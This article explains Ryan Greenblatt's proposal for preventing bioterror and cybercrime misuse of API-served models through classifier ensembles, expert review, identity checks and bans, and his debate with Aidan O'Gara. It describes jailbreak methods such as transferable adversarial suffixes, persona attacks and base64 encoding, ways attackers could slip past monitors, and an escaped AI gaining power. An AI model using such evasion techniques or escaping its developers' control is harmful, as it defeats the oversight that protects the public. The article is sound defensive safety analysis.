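# Ryan Greenblatt on managing catastrophic misuse without adversarially robust AI models

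## The 2023 dispute over jailbreak-proof models

Ryan Greenblatt published *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* on the forum LessWrong on 16 January 2024. The post is about how an AI company could sell access to a dangerous model without enabling a bioweapons attack or a wave of cybercrime. Greenblatt claims that the company can watch what users ask, have people read the most suspicious requests, and ban and report the users behind them, so it does not need a model that withstands every attempt to trick it. He is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI systems acting against their developers. According to a note on Redwood's copy of the post, he wrote most of the text, in his own voice, and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, contributed some of it.

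An API lets users send requests, or queries, to a model that stays on the company's own computers, so the company can see every query and cut a user off. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and Greenblatt says his approach does not help there. A jailbreak is any input designed to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Greenblatt uses the word for all adversarial attacks, whether a person writes them or a program searches for them. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone is looking for inputs that make it fail. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that judges whether a query or an answer is dangerous. Because it is also a model, attackers can try to fool it in the same way. A red team is a group of people a company hires to test its safeguards by attacking its system.

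Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023) appeared on the AI Alignment Forum on 11 December. Greenblatt replied the next day with a long comment, which he later reworked into the January post. O'Gara's profile on a sister forum, under the name aogara, lists an internship as a research engineer at the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit.

### O'Gara's case for robustness research

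Safety researchers had mostly discussed robustness in connection with scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. O'Gara wanted to add misuse by people as a second reason to care about robustness.

O'Gara wrote that AI might help with cyberattacks, mass manipulation or weapons of mass destruction, and he found biological terrorism the most convincing of these threats. Undergraduates in a class at MIT had used a jailbreak to get chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with advice on obtaining them. O'Gara acknowledged that the chatbots of the day lacked key information, and that it was not clear they were more useful to a terrorist than a textbook or a search engine. He was concerned about later models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Congress that models two or three years on might well be able to fill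 in all the missing steps.

Companies had trained their models to refuse such requests, but some prompts got around the refusals. O'Gara cited an experiment by Zou and colleagues, who used access to a model's internals to search for text that would make it misbehave, and found that the same text often worked on other companies' models. The attacks succeeded 46.9% of the time on GPT-4 and 2.1% of the time on Claude 2. A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. O'Gara also cited Shah and colleagues, who automated an attack that persuades a model to adopt a different persona. It got harmful answers from Claude 2 in 61.0% of cases and from GPT-4 in 42.5%, compared with 0.23% for GPT-4 without the persona. All these figures describe 2023 models that their makers have since replaced.

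O'Gara doubted that the problem would go away by itself, because ten years of research and thousands of papers had not solved it. Nicholas Carlini, a leading figure in the field, estimated that 90% of published defences were more or less useless. On CIFAR-10, a simple benchmark in which a model sorts small images into ten categories, the most robust models in the world still failed on three inputs in ten, even when the attacker could make only limited changes. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini illustrates the standard of the work with a paper from a top security conference, which reported that its model grew more accurate under attack. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell from about 92% to 5%.

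O'Gara's evidence included Redwood Research's own failed attempt to train a system that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. Redwood used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and training the model on them. The system still failed on randomly chosen prompts, and one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a plainly violent passage that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being violent. Redwood did not claim this proved that the method cannot work, since its own training choices may have been at fault.

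Other researchers read the record similarly. The nonprofit FAR.AI had argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the safety community too readily assumed robustness would come with general capability, even though superhuman game-playing systems had proved easy to attack. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, wrote that jailbreaks were still far from solved. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, partly blamed the slow progress on researchers chasing target metrics with improvised defences, most of which later evaluations showed to be flawed. Greenblatt did not dispute that progress had been slow, but he thought it plausible, though he was very unsure, that the first dangerously powerful models would be considerably more robust by default.

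O'Gara's argument bears most directly on Greenblatt's proposal where it holds that attackers can also fool monitors, such as a second model that checks the first model's inputs or outputs. A filter could block the gibberish-like text that Zou and colleagues found, but an attacker could then look for text that works and also reads naturally enough to pass. Helbling and colleagues had stopped the attack by asking the model to review its own answers, but they had not tried attacking the review. O'Gara suggested doing so by telling the model to copy into its answer a second adversarial string, aimed at the reviewer. An older study of ten methods for detecting attacks on image classifiers had found that new attacks could fool all of them. Another, by He and colleagues in 2017, had found that a combination of several weak defences was also weak.

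That last result seems to count against relying on several classifiers at once, as Greenblatt wants to do. However, the attacker in that setting, like those in most of the studies on O'Gara's list, could adapt to the defence without being banned for trying. Greenblatt and O'Gara went on to argue about whether the old results carry over to a company that bans people.

O'Gara concluded that robustness should get more researchers and more money. He thought progress was possible, partly because few researchers had studied realistic attackers. Text might also be easier to defend than images, because an attacker cannot alter it by imperceptibly small amounts. He mentioned that a company serving a model over an API could monitor suspicious activity and block malicious users, which is the basic idea of Greenblatt's plan. His whole case holds only if closed models are more dangerous than the ones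 anyone can download, and if bad actors can query the closed models.

### What it would cost to read every query

Greenblatt agreed with almost all of this but thought O'Gara underrated the alternatives. He proposed keeping dangerous biology out of the main model and offering it only through a separate API to users who had proved their identity. Several classifiers would pick out the most suspicious queries for human experts to review, and anyone they caught would be banned and reported to the FBI. He expected this to work with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2, since a would-be bioterrorist probably needs hundreds of queries and large-scale cybercrime needs far more.

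O'Gara, who comments on the forum as aog, liked the plan but objected that it still relies on automated monitoring, so weaker classifiers make it either more expensive or less effective. Only a plan with no classifiers, in which people read everything, would gain nothing from robustness, so he worked out what that would cost.

A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month. If a subscriber sends ten queries a day, or 300 a month, and a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each, the review takes an hour and a quarter per month. That costs $6.25 if the reviewer earns $5 an hour, $12.50 at $10 and $18.75 at $15. To illustrate the total cost, O'Gara used Google Search, which handles roughly 3 trillion searches a year. Reviewing them at one cent each would cost $30 billion. He put Search's yearly revenue at $162 billion and its expenses at $118 billion, so review would take about two-thirds of its profit.

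The second estimate is more favorable than the first. One cent per search assumes that a reviewer earns $5 an hour and checks 500 searches an hour, spending about seven seconds on each. At 15 seconds each, the reviews would cost more than $60 billion and leave no profit. O'Gara thought that a safety-minded company might pay this much, but that other companies and their investors might strongly oppose it.

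Greenblatt proposed that people review only the most suspicious 0.01% to 1% of queries, depending on the use. On O'Gara's assumptions, reviewing 1% would mean reading three queries per subscriber per month, at a cost of 6 to 19 cents. At the scale of Google Search, it would cost $300 million a year. These estimates are a little low, because Greenblatt wanted experts to audit the biology queries carefully. An expert paid $60 an hour who spent five minutes on each query would cost $15 for the same three queries. However, he proposed charging biology users considerably more, partly to cover such costs.

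The cost of review is therefore manageable if classifiers can pick the right 1% of queries. O'Gara doubted that they could. He wrote that review would cost 99% less if a system could reliably discard 99% of queries as safe, but that attacks on detection systems often succeed in 50% or even 100% of attempts. Greenblatt replied that the success rate per attempt was the wrong measure, because a monitor can miss most dangerous queries and still catch a person who has to send a hundred of them. He also suspected that the attackers in those studies had been able to make repeated attempts against defences unlike the ones he had in mind.

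O'Gara conceded the point for the paper he had cited, but added that others had reached similar success rates against models such as Claude that already had several defences. As far as he knew, though, Anthropic did not ban people who attempted misuse, so nobody had tested that part of the plan, and he expected it to help a lot. He also thought a model like Claude 2 could probably reach the reliability Greenblatt needed. He still worried that future attackers might get past the monitor more than 95% of the time, through new kinds of attack or through models that take images as well as text. Greenblatt was less concerned about images, at least for biology, because the danger lies in the text the model produces, and some of the classifiers can judge that without the image. However, a monitor that is given less information is harder to fool but also worse at detecting ordinary misuse.

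By this stage both men treated the disagreement as empirical. Greenblatt said that a red team with realistic means could prove him wrong if nobody could find countermeasures good enough to stop it. O'Gara sketched an experiment in which researchers would hide 100 malicious queries among a trillion, perhaps attach an identity to every query, and give the defender a model that refuses, an attack detector and a fixed budget for human review. He noted that nobody had yet publicly built or tested any of these defences.

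### Whether misuse is the right problem to work on

Greenblatt accepted that better robustness would help considerably, both in the main model and in the monitors. He also disagreed about priorities. He doubted that preventing misuse over an API was the best thing to work on for most people who want to do good, even if the safeguards turned out to be hard to build. He thought work on AI takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals seize control, was generally worth more. He went through four kinds of misuse to explain why.

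Cybercrime must be very large in scale to do catastrophic damage, and Greenblatt guessed that the same is true of persuasion. Society would probably notice well before the harm became equivalent to more than 10 million deaths. Governments could then restrict access to powerful models. He thought this would be politically feasible and have limited downsides, since the restrictions would last less than ten years before AI made human labour obsolete. Damage far below the 10-million-death threshold would still be a disaster for a great many people, so the argument helps to rank misuse against takeover but does not justify a company ignoring misuse. Greenblatt himself wrote that AI companies should manage catastrophic misuse.

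He was less sure about bioterrorism. He was not convinced that competent AI help would make an attack with more than 100 million deaths much more likely, because attackers would still have to get things to work in a physical laboratory and few reasonably competent people want to kill on that scale. Companies could also leave the biology out of the training data. He acknowledged that many people who knew more than he did thought the risk was large and said some of their reasons were too dangerous to publish. Readers cannot weigh unpublished reasons, so this is the weakest part of his case.

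His last example was unauthorised AI research. If the world had to pause AI development, people might use existing models to continue it in secret. Society might not notice in time, but the companies could, by checking random samples of what their users were doing.

O'Gara replied that these arguments apply to rogue AI too. If catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about a rogue AI causing sudden extinction. Greenblatt agreed up to a point, but he thought that an AI that had escaped its developers' control differed from a human user in important ways. A human terrorist has to ask the right questions, hide them from the monitors and solve whatever the model cannot. An escaped AI could do the planning itself and work for months, over tens of thousands of queries, with no company watching. People might notice and still be unable to shut it down. It could also gain power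 without any sudden catastrophe, for example by allying with a rogue state. His ranking of these risks fits the odds he gave later. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a January 2026 conversation with Shlegeris, he put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, and the probability that AI development goes catastrophically wrong in any way, including takeover, at about 50%.

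Another commenter argued that work on misuse matters politically because governments will regulate dangerous models only once somebody has shown that the models are frightening. Greenblatt agreed, but pointed out that this is a reason to test what models can do rather than to build safeguards.

In his final reply, O'Gara said he wanted robustness to count as useful safety research and had never called it the best choice for any particular person. He expected the field to grow to about 10,000 people by the end of the decade, and he thought the few directions it then favoured, mainly scalable oversight and the study of models' inner workings, could not absorb them all. He thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the safety research being done at the time. Greenblatt replied that he agreed with basically all of this, and apologised for a comment that had not directly answered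 the post.

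## The January 2024 proposal and its arithmetic

The biology half of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* is about a small team of would-be bioterrorists who are not top experts. Without AI, they would struggle to come up with good ideas and would get stuck while manufacturing the weapon. Greenblatt suggests Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, as a possible example. A model could help such a team just by giving them the advice that human experts would refuse to give, even if it were not superhuman.

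Greenblatt, who notes that he is not a biosecurity expert, assumes that the team needs the equivalent of many hours of advice rather than five minutes, which he takes to mean at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. A model seems unlikely to him to give a useful answer in one go to a question as broad as how to build a really bad bioweapon, so the team would have to go back and forth with it. The rest of the plan depends on this assumption, because someone who must send hundreds of dangerous queries gives the company hundreds of chances to notice. In a footnote he considers the possibility that 1 to 30 queries are enough, because the model occasionally has an excellent high-level idea or works like a much better Google and points to the ideal source. He thinks this probably would not help a bioterrorist much, but says the whole disagreement might depend on it.

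A later laboratory trial offers a rough check. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the internet. The model users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and participants attended about 37 sessions, so each model user sent roughly 850 prompts. Only 5.2% of the model users completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

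So novices do seem to ask for help hundreds of times, and for most of them, hundreds of answers were not enough. But the trial does not show how many answers a person needs, and newer models may help someone get further with fewer. Many of the 850 prompts were probably questions any biology student might ask, such as how to keep cells alive. A monitor has little reason to flag those, so perhaps only a small fraction of an attacker's queries could expose him.

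### The safeguards on a biology model

The company starts by leaving biology out of the main model's training data, particularly synthetic biology and virology, and checks that the model is bad at the subject. If no customer needs answers about biology, it can stop there. If some do, it trains the main model further on the excluded data and offers this second model through a separate API endpoint. Most customers never use that endpoint, so the company can make access to it slow and expensive without annoying them.

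Users of the biology model must pass a "know your customer" (KYC) check, for example by submitting a passport. This makes it hard for one person to hold several accounts and helps prosecutors identify users. The company also charges more for this model, perhaps five times the normal price, to discourage unnecessary use and pay for the other safeguards. It trains the model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Greenblatt asks only that the model be as robust as GPT-4 or Claude 2 and says this training is not very important to the plan.

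Monitoring matters much more. An ensemble of classifiers examines the queries and answers for signs of bioterrorism and of attempts to jailbreak the model. Greenblatt wants the classifiers to differ, so that an input that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. One might run on a model as capable as the biology model and another on a weaker one, and their training data could differ too. Some might receive only the query or only the answer, and others might receive a version with random parts missing or the wording randomly changed. To save money, the company could apply a random selection of these checks to each query. It could also give the ensemble the user's earlier queries, background and stated reason for wanting access, and even train it on secret information about biological risks.

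Using several base models may add less protection than it seems to, because attacks like the one by Zou and colleagues often carry over from one company's model to another's. Hiding text from a classifier can also make it miss ordinary misuse. Greenblatt had run into this in his work on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. A monitor shown a piece of code but not the problem it is meant to solve cannot easily tell whether the code is wrong.

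Biology experts then read the queries that the ensemble rates most suspicious, perhaps the top 1%, along with the model's answers. They might also read a random sample, or at least a few queries from every user. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the user permanently, refers the case to the FBI and considers suing for breach of contract. It may also ban the user's close associates for a time and look for connections to banned people in later KYC checks. An attempted jailbreak is enough for a permanent ban and possibly a lawsuit, even if the reviewers see no sign of bioterrorism.

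The bans are meant to stop attackers from learning by trial and error. Researchers who break a defence usually try something, see how it fails, change it and try again, often thousands of times. A user of the biology model can see whether the model answered, but not whether the monitor flagged the query. In his original comment, Greenblatt wrote that users should not find out that they had failed to evade the monitor until the company banned them. The plan fails if someone can jailbreak the biology model and also get past the monitors every time. Greenblatt hopes that very few people could work out how to do this with so few attempts.

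### Optional measures and the proposed test

Greenblatt lists several optional additions. The company could reject queries that do not seem to be about biology, in case one is a biology question disguised well enough to get past the monitors. It could also reject moderately suspicious queries or send them to a weaker model that cannot help much with a weapon. This costs far less than expert review, so the company could divert the most suspicious 2% of queries even if it could only afford to review the top 0.2%. However, a user who notices the refusal or the weaker answer learns something about what the monitor catches and can start to experiment.

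The company could also pause a user's access when several of their queries are waiting for review. This measure is on an optional list, but it looks more important than that because the ensemble does not withhold answers, so the user keeps receiving them until a reviewer gets to the case. At the pace of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a user would send 100 queries in four or five days, while a user with a script could send them in minutes.

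Another addition is an automated system that reads the forums where people share jailbreaks, tests the new ones and turns them into training data for the classifiers. A person would approve each update, and the company would have to prevent anyone from corrupting the classifiers by planting false examples. It could also search recent queries for anything that resembles the new jailbreaks.

Greenblatt proposes testing the safeguards with several red teams that include experts in both biology and language models. If a team can get about 50 varied bioterrorism queries answered without a very high chance of being caught, the safeguards are not good enough. The teams know the general design but not necessarily the unpublished details. Before they try the real system, they can practise on other companies' APIs, or build a replica of the whole system from open-weight models and attack it as often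 as they like.

Testing with a small number of teams can reveal that a system is bad, but it is not enough to prove that a system is very good. If the true chance of catching a team were only 55%, the company would still catch all five of five teams about one time in 20. It would need to catch about 500 teams in a row to support a figure like 99.4% with the same confidence, unless it also used the rate at which the monitor flagged individual queries as evidence.

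*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) later described a fuller test for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, a red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how long each member spends per success. When the developer would have banned a member, it tells them so and adds time to their score instead of closing the account, because people who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results vary more. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. The developer then estimates whether the total delay would discourage enough attackers to keep the expected harm below a set limit.

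Clymer and colleagues therefore treat a ban as a delay, while Greenblatt's calculation treats it as the end of the attempt. The developer they describe also blocks harmful requests immediately and warns users before banning them. This stops more of the dangerous answers but shows attackers where the limits are.

### How reliable the monitoring has to be

Greenblatt's example begins with a company that can afford expert review of 0.1% of the queries to its biology model. Since real misuse is rare, almost everything the monitor flags will be harmless, so 0.1% is also roughly the false positive rate the company can afford. He then supposes that an attack takes 100 dangerous queries and that the monitor, at this setting, flags each of them with a probability of only 5%, even though the attacker is competent. The chance of missing one query is 0.95, and the chance of missing all of them is 0.95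 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%:

P(caught) = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

A monitor that flags only one dangerous query in 20 can work here because the company only needs to catch the attacker once, though it would be terrible at filtering out individual queries. On average, the first flag comes at about the twentieth query. Greenblatt added that a company might want to aim for a more than 99.4% chance of catching the attacker.

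His post gives no figures for other cases, but the same formula supplies them. This table shows the chance of catching an attacker for different numbers of queries and different detection rates:

| Dangerous queries needed | 1% detection rate | 5% detection rate | 20% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
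| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |

At a 5% detection rate, the plan works well when misuse takes 100 queries but badly when it takes 10. Greenblatt's footnote about 1 to 30 dangerous queries covers the range in the table where the plan stops working, and some readers expected that misuse of stronger models would take that few. Clymer and colleagues also say their argument is difficult to make for threats where a small number of requests can cause significant harm.

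The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous query they read. Suppose users send a million harmless queries and an attacker sends 100 dangerous ones. The monitor flags about 1,000 of the harmless queries and 5 of the dangerous ones, and reviewers read them all. If they recognise only half of the dangerous queries they read, the effective detection rate falls to 2.5% and the chance of catching the attacker falls to 92%. If they recognise one in five, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 63%. A reviewer who has just read several hundred harmless queries could easily miss a subtle question about a laboratory technique, although seeing the user's earlier queries would help.

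The arithmetic also assumes that the monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each query. But an attacker who finds wording that every classifier misses can use it for all 100 queries. Suppose that half of all attackers have found such wording, and that the monitor flags 10% of the queries from the other half. The average detection rate is still 5%, but the company catches only about half of the attackers. Greenblatt's random omissions and paraphrases should help, because the classifiers would judge slightly different text each time. His test could also reveal the problem, because it counts how many teams the company catches instead of averaging over queries.

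The ban also has to keep the attacker out. If he could open a new account after every ban, the company would ban him about five times over 100 queries, and he would still finish. So the passport check has to make it hard to get half a dozen identities.

Greenblatt raised the possibility that more than 200 people would try to build bioweapons with the model. If each has a 0.6% chance of getting away with it, about one of them will. He says the company should commit in advance to act if the FBI has more than three open investigations into bioweapons attempts that involved the model. The company would then have to either shut the endpoint down or make the monitoring substantially more reliable, for example by paying for more review and raising the price. It could also study the cases it caught to see how well the safeguards worked.

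The rule works well if his other assumptions hold. When attackers come one after another, the company has about a 98% chance of catching four of them before any succeeds. But if half of them can evade the monitor completely, an average of about four will have succeeded by the time the company opens its fourth investigation. If they all share a method that the monitor never detects, the company won't open any investigations.

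### Whether a 5% detection rate is realistic

O'Gara thought this rate was achievable in 2023 but feared that later attacks would push it below 5%. Any such drop would lower the share of attackers the company catches in Greenblatt's example below 99.4%. If attacks succeeded 99% of the time, the company would catch 63%.

The choice of classifier makes a large difference. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a July 2025 post on a test of commercial monitoring products, reported that some of them detected almost nothing when the tester asked a harmful question directly or used a new jailbreak, such as writing the question in base64, a text encoding. A company that bought the wrong product could therefore fall below 5%, even against attackers with no special skill. Asking general-purpose models whether the question was harmful worked much better. However, the same models sometimes answered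 questions that they had correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than 50% for Mistral Large. This supports Greenblatt's decision to rely on a separate monitor more than on refusals.

O'Gara also worried about attacks hidden in images. Greenblatt suggested compressing each image before a monitor sees it, which could destroy the small changes that these attacks depend on. He thought attackers had beaten this defence before when they had full access to the compression method, but a company can keep its method secret. He was fairly optimistic about adding randomness to the compression, which he did not think anyone had tested.

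### Cybercrime and fine-tuning

Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is not massively superhuman does cybercrime damage mainly by making their work cheaper. Greenblatt estimated that a company that wants to keep the damage below $100 million might only have to ensure that no more than 100,000 cybercrime queries get through. That works out to $1,000 of damage per query, a figure he did not explain. If it is roughly right, the company can miss far more cybercrime queries than bioterrorism queries.

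The company has fewer tools, however. A useful general model will probably be able to write malicious code, so the company cannot move that ability to a separate endpoint. The safeguards have to cover the main API, so they must be cheap. Greenblatt would have weaker models check every query and use the more expensive classifiers only on a random sample and on queries the weaker models flag as somewhat suspicious. People would review perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. The company would still ban offenders, but it may not be able to demand identification from every customer of its main product. Without KYC, a banned user can come back under another name.

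In that case, Greenblatt suggested, the company could at least estimate the total number of cybercrime queries and the likely damage, and require KYC if the damage passed some threshold. Even a poor monitor could make this feasible because the volume is so high. If it flagged one cybercrime query in a thousand, 100,000 such queries would still produce about 100 flags. But to estimate the total from those flags, the company has to know the monitor's detection rate. If the true rate is a tenth of what the company believes, the damage is ten times its estimate. Reading a random sample of all queries avoids this problem, but the sample has to be large. If the API handles a billion queries, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten of the cybercrime queries.

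Monitoring the main API also means that strangers may read ordinary customers' queries, and Greenblatt thought that privacy concerns might block the plan. The company could remove some personal details before review, but he mainly wanted companies to set the expectation that queries to powerful models are not private, much as emails to a contractor are not. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, US law generally gives companies enough flexibility to monitor their services when necessary, although the Electronic Communications Privacy Act sets some limits.

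Many companies also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which Greenblatt thought made preventing misuse notably more complicated. A customer could train the model on material that the monitors were not trained on, and a classifier with no training in virology may fail to flag a dangerous answer about it. The customer could also restore the biology that the company had left out of the main model. Greenblatt thought that mitigations were still possible and suggested letting customers fine-tune powerful models only under large corporate contracts.

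## Readers' objections and Greenblatt's later views on open-weight models

Most readers who commented on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* liked the plan. One had assumed that companies would do something similar once the risks became serious, and suggested a chain of filters. The first filter would use little compute and pass on the most suspicious queries, plus a few random ones to show what it misses. A second filter would use more compute and do the same, and people would read the queries it passed on.

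Another reader thought the problem was probably not that complicated and safety culture was probably the only bottleneck. Greenblatt was less confident, and in the post he calls the measures non-trivial and says it is unclear whether companies will adopt them by default. Even a careful company could also have ended up with a bad monitor by buying one of the commercial products that did badly in the July 2025 test.

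### Models that know more than the experts

One commenter supported the plan for the near term but doubted that it would last. The attackers Greenblatt considers want advice that human experts could give but won't. The commenter pointed out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already seemed better than human experts at its task, and that drug-discovery systems might soon be better than experts at finding toxic substances. Such a model might make real progress on a bioweapon from one broad question. An attacker would then need only a handful of queries, too few for Greenblatt's monitoring to catch them reliably.

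Stronger models would also attract stronger attackers. A government has little reason to jailbreak a model that is only as good as the scientists it can hire, but it might try hard to exploit a better one. Greenblatt's deterrents would work poorly against a government, which can issue its own passports and has less to fear from the FBI. The commenter suspected that companies would eventually need a more principled solution to security or have to avoid training such models.

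Greenblatt agreed, but thought this might happen only after AI had radically transformed the world, for example by making all human labour obsolete. In that case, humans might not have to solve the problem themselves. The main exception he could imagine was a tool that designs drugs, viruses or proteins and does most of the work from start to finish. He hoped such a tool would be narrow enough for a person to screen every request, but still found the prospect pretty scary.

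A company could probably afford to have an expert screen every request to a specialised tool, since an extra $5 or so per request would matter little to a drug company. The expert could also stop a dangerous request before the tool answered it. But the expert would get only one chance, and would have to recognise a harmful design that might be beyond human experts' understanding.

Greenblatt's hope about timing looks weaker now. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, even though human labour is not obsolete. But doing well on these tests falls far short of inventing a weapon in one answer.

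### Customers who leave for a laxer company

Another commenter imagined a biology student who engineers viral DNA to make vaccines. If the monitor mistook this for bioterrorism and the company temporarily banned the student, the student would switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and might even pay more for it. This would give companies an incentive to ignore risks. A careful company could sell only to industry experts, but another company would then serve students and recent graduates. The commenter thought this group included the least trustworthy people who could plausibly build a bioweapon.

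Greenblatt's plan would burden this student less than the comment suggests, because a flag only sends the query to a biology expert, who should be able to recognise vaccine research. But the student would still have to hand over a passport, pay perhaps five times the normal price and let strangers read unpublished work. If the company adopted the optional pause, the student would also lose access whenever several queries were waiting for review. Virologists would lose access more often than other customers because their harmless queries look the most like dangerous ones. The student would therefore have a reason to switch even if the company never banned anyone by mistake.

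The commenter suggested that the company work with universities and reward students who find jailbreaks with refunds and cash prizes. This would be a cheap way to test the safeguards, but it would weaken the part of Greenblatt's plan that prevents trial and error, because an attacker enrolled at a participating university could practise without risking a permanent ban. The company could avoid most of this problem by giving students a separate copy of the system without the dangerous biology.

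### Models that anyone can download

A customer who dislikes these checks can also avoid them by using an open-weight model. A commenter who tested models for bioweapons risk called open models the hard part of the problem and thought the post's introduction should at least mention them.

Leaving biology out of the training data may not help much with an open-weight model, because the dangerous knowledge is public and someone can train the model on it later. The commenter guessed that this would take less than 5% of the original training compute and be much easier than reading and understanding thousands of papers. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 5% would be $5 million, which is too much for most amateurs, but the true figure could be far lower. If the guess is right, developers must either withhold such models or find a training method that makes the knowledge much more expensive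 to add. The commenter also worried that as hardware and algorithms improved, groups or wealthy individuals could train dangerous models of their own.

Greenblatt replied that he hoped to prevent the release of such models, and that his post assumed a company had already made its model hard to steal. In response, he added the note in the introduction that excludes open models from his approach. There he suggests keeping models closed if they make bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences are strong enough or other steps in making a weapon are difficult enough.

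The commenter thought it might already be too late. As part of red-team work, they had fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to design bioweapons, and reported that it gave much scarier information than a Google search. Greenblatt thought it pretty unlikely that such models, fine-tuned with early-2024 methods, changed the difficulty of making a bioweapon by more than a factor of four. He wondered whether the commenter meant something more like 25% easier, which could still be scary.

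The commenter's guess was closer to 4 than to 1.25, but it covered both how likely a bad actor is to try and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Because these multiply, the expected number of successful attacks rises 16-fold if both rise fourfold, but only 56% if both rise by a factor of 1.25. A third reader complained that such factors need to mean something specific. Greenblatt explained that he had meant the reduction in time or money for some group of people. He and the commenter were therefore partly discussing different quantities, and neither had measured any of them.

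### A trial with novices

To settle the question, Greenblatt proposed giving biology undergraduates a synthetic biology project that uses many of the skills that making a bioweapon seems to require. Half, chosen at random, could use a language model. Both groups would get training in the tools they had, the projects would ideally last more than four weeks, and experts would judge the results.

A trial that Hong and colleagues ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 came close to this design. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory in four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble two circular pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which participants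 had used a model.

Very few people completed all three core tasks, whether they had a model or only the internet, but the models seemed to help more with individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet, though this difference could be due to chance. The model users had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

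This is closer to 1.25 than to 4, even though the models were much newer than the ones in the 2024 argument. But nobody had fine-tuned them to help with bioweapons, as the commenter had done, and a higher success rate is not the same as a lower cost. The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model users to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three.

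The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, and the trial does not show how much a model would help with that. Some of the participants' trouble came from the models, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A newer model or a more skilled user might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

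### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. Greenblatt thought other companies probably had similarly capable models or soon would. In June he considered what would happen if companies released them with open weights.

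He estimated that this would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where no such open models exist and closed models have good safeguards. An expected number is an average over what might happen. In most years nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of an enormous death toll. Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and thought the open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like that by somewhat more than 0.1%. With exactly 0.1%, the calculation is:

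0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

The rest of the 100,000 has to come from a higher probability or from worse pandemics. If every pandemic killed 30 million people, the added risk would have to be about 0.33% a year. If the added risk were 0.1% a year, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million. Greenblatt stressed that pandemic deaths have a heavy tail, so rare, extreme cases account for much of the average. He also worried that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings in the United States.

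The estimate depends heavily on how many people would try. One reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that a contest held by the security expert Bruce Schneier had produced plenty of ideas for cheap, destructive terrorist plots that did not require bioweapons, yet terrorists don't seem to carry out such attacks. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of potential bioterrorists greatly reduces the risk, but replied that a probability this low requires only a few slightly competent attempts.

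### Why he thought open weights might still be worth it

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. He still thought the releases were probably beneficial overall, because they could reduce the risk of AI takeover, which he considered a much larger problem than misuse. Researchers outside the companies can retrain an open-weight model as they like and study its inner workings. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

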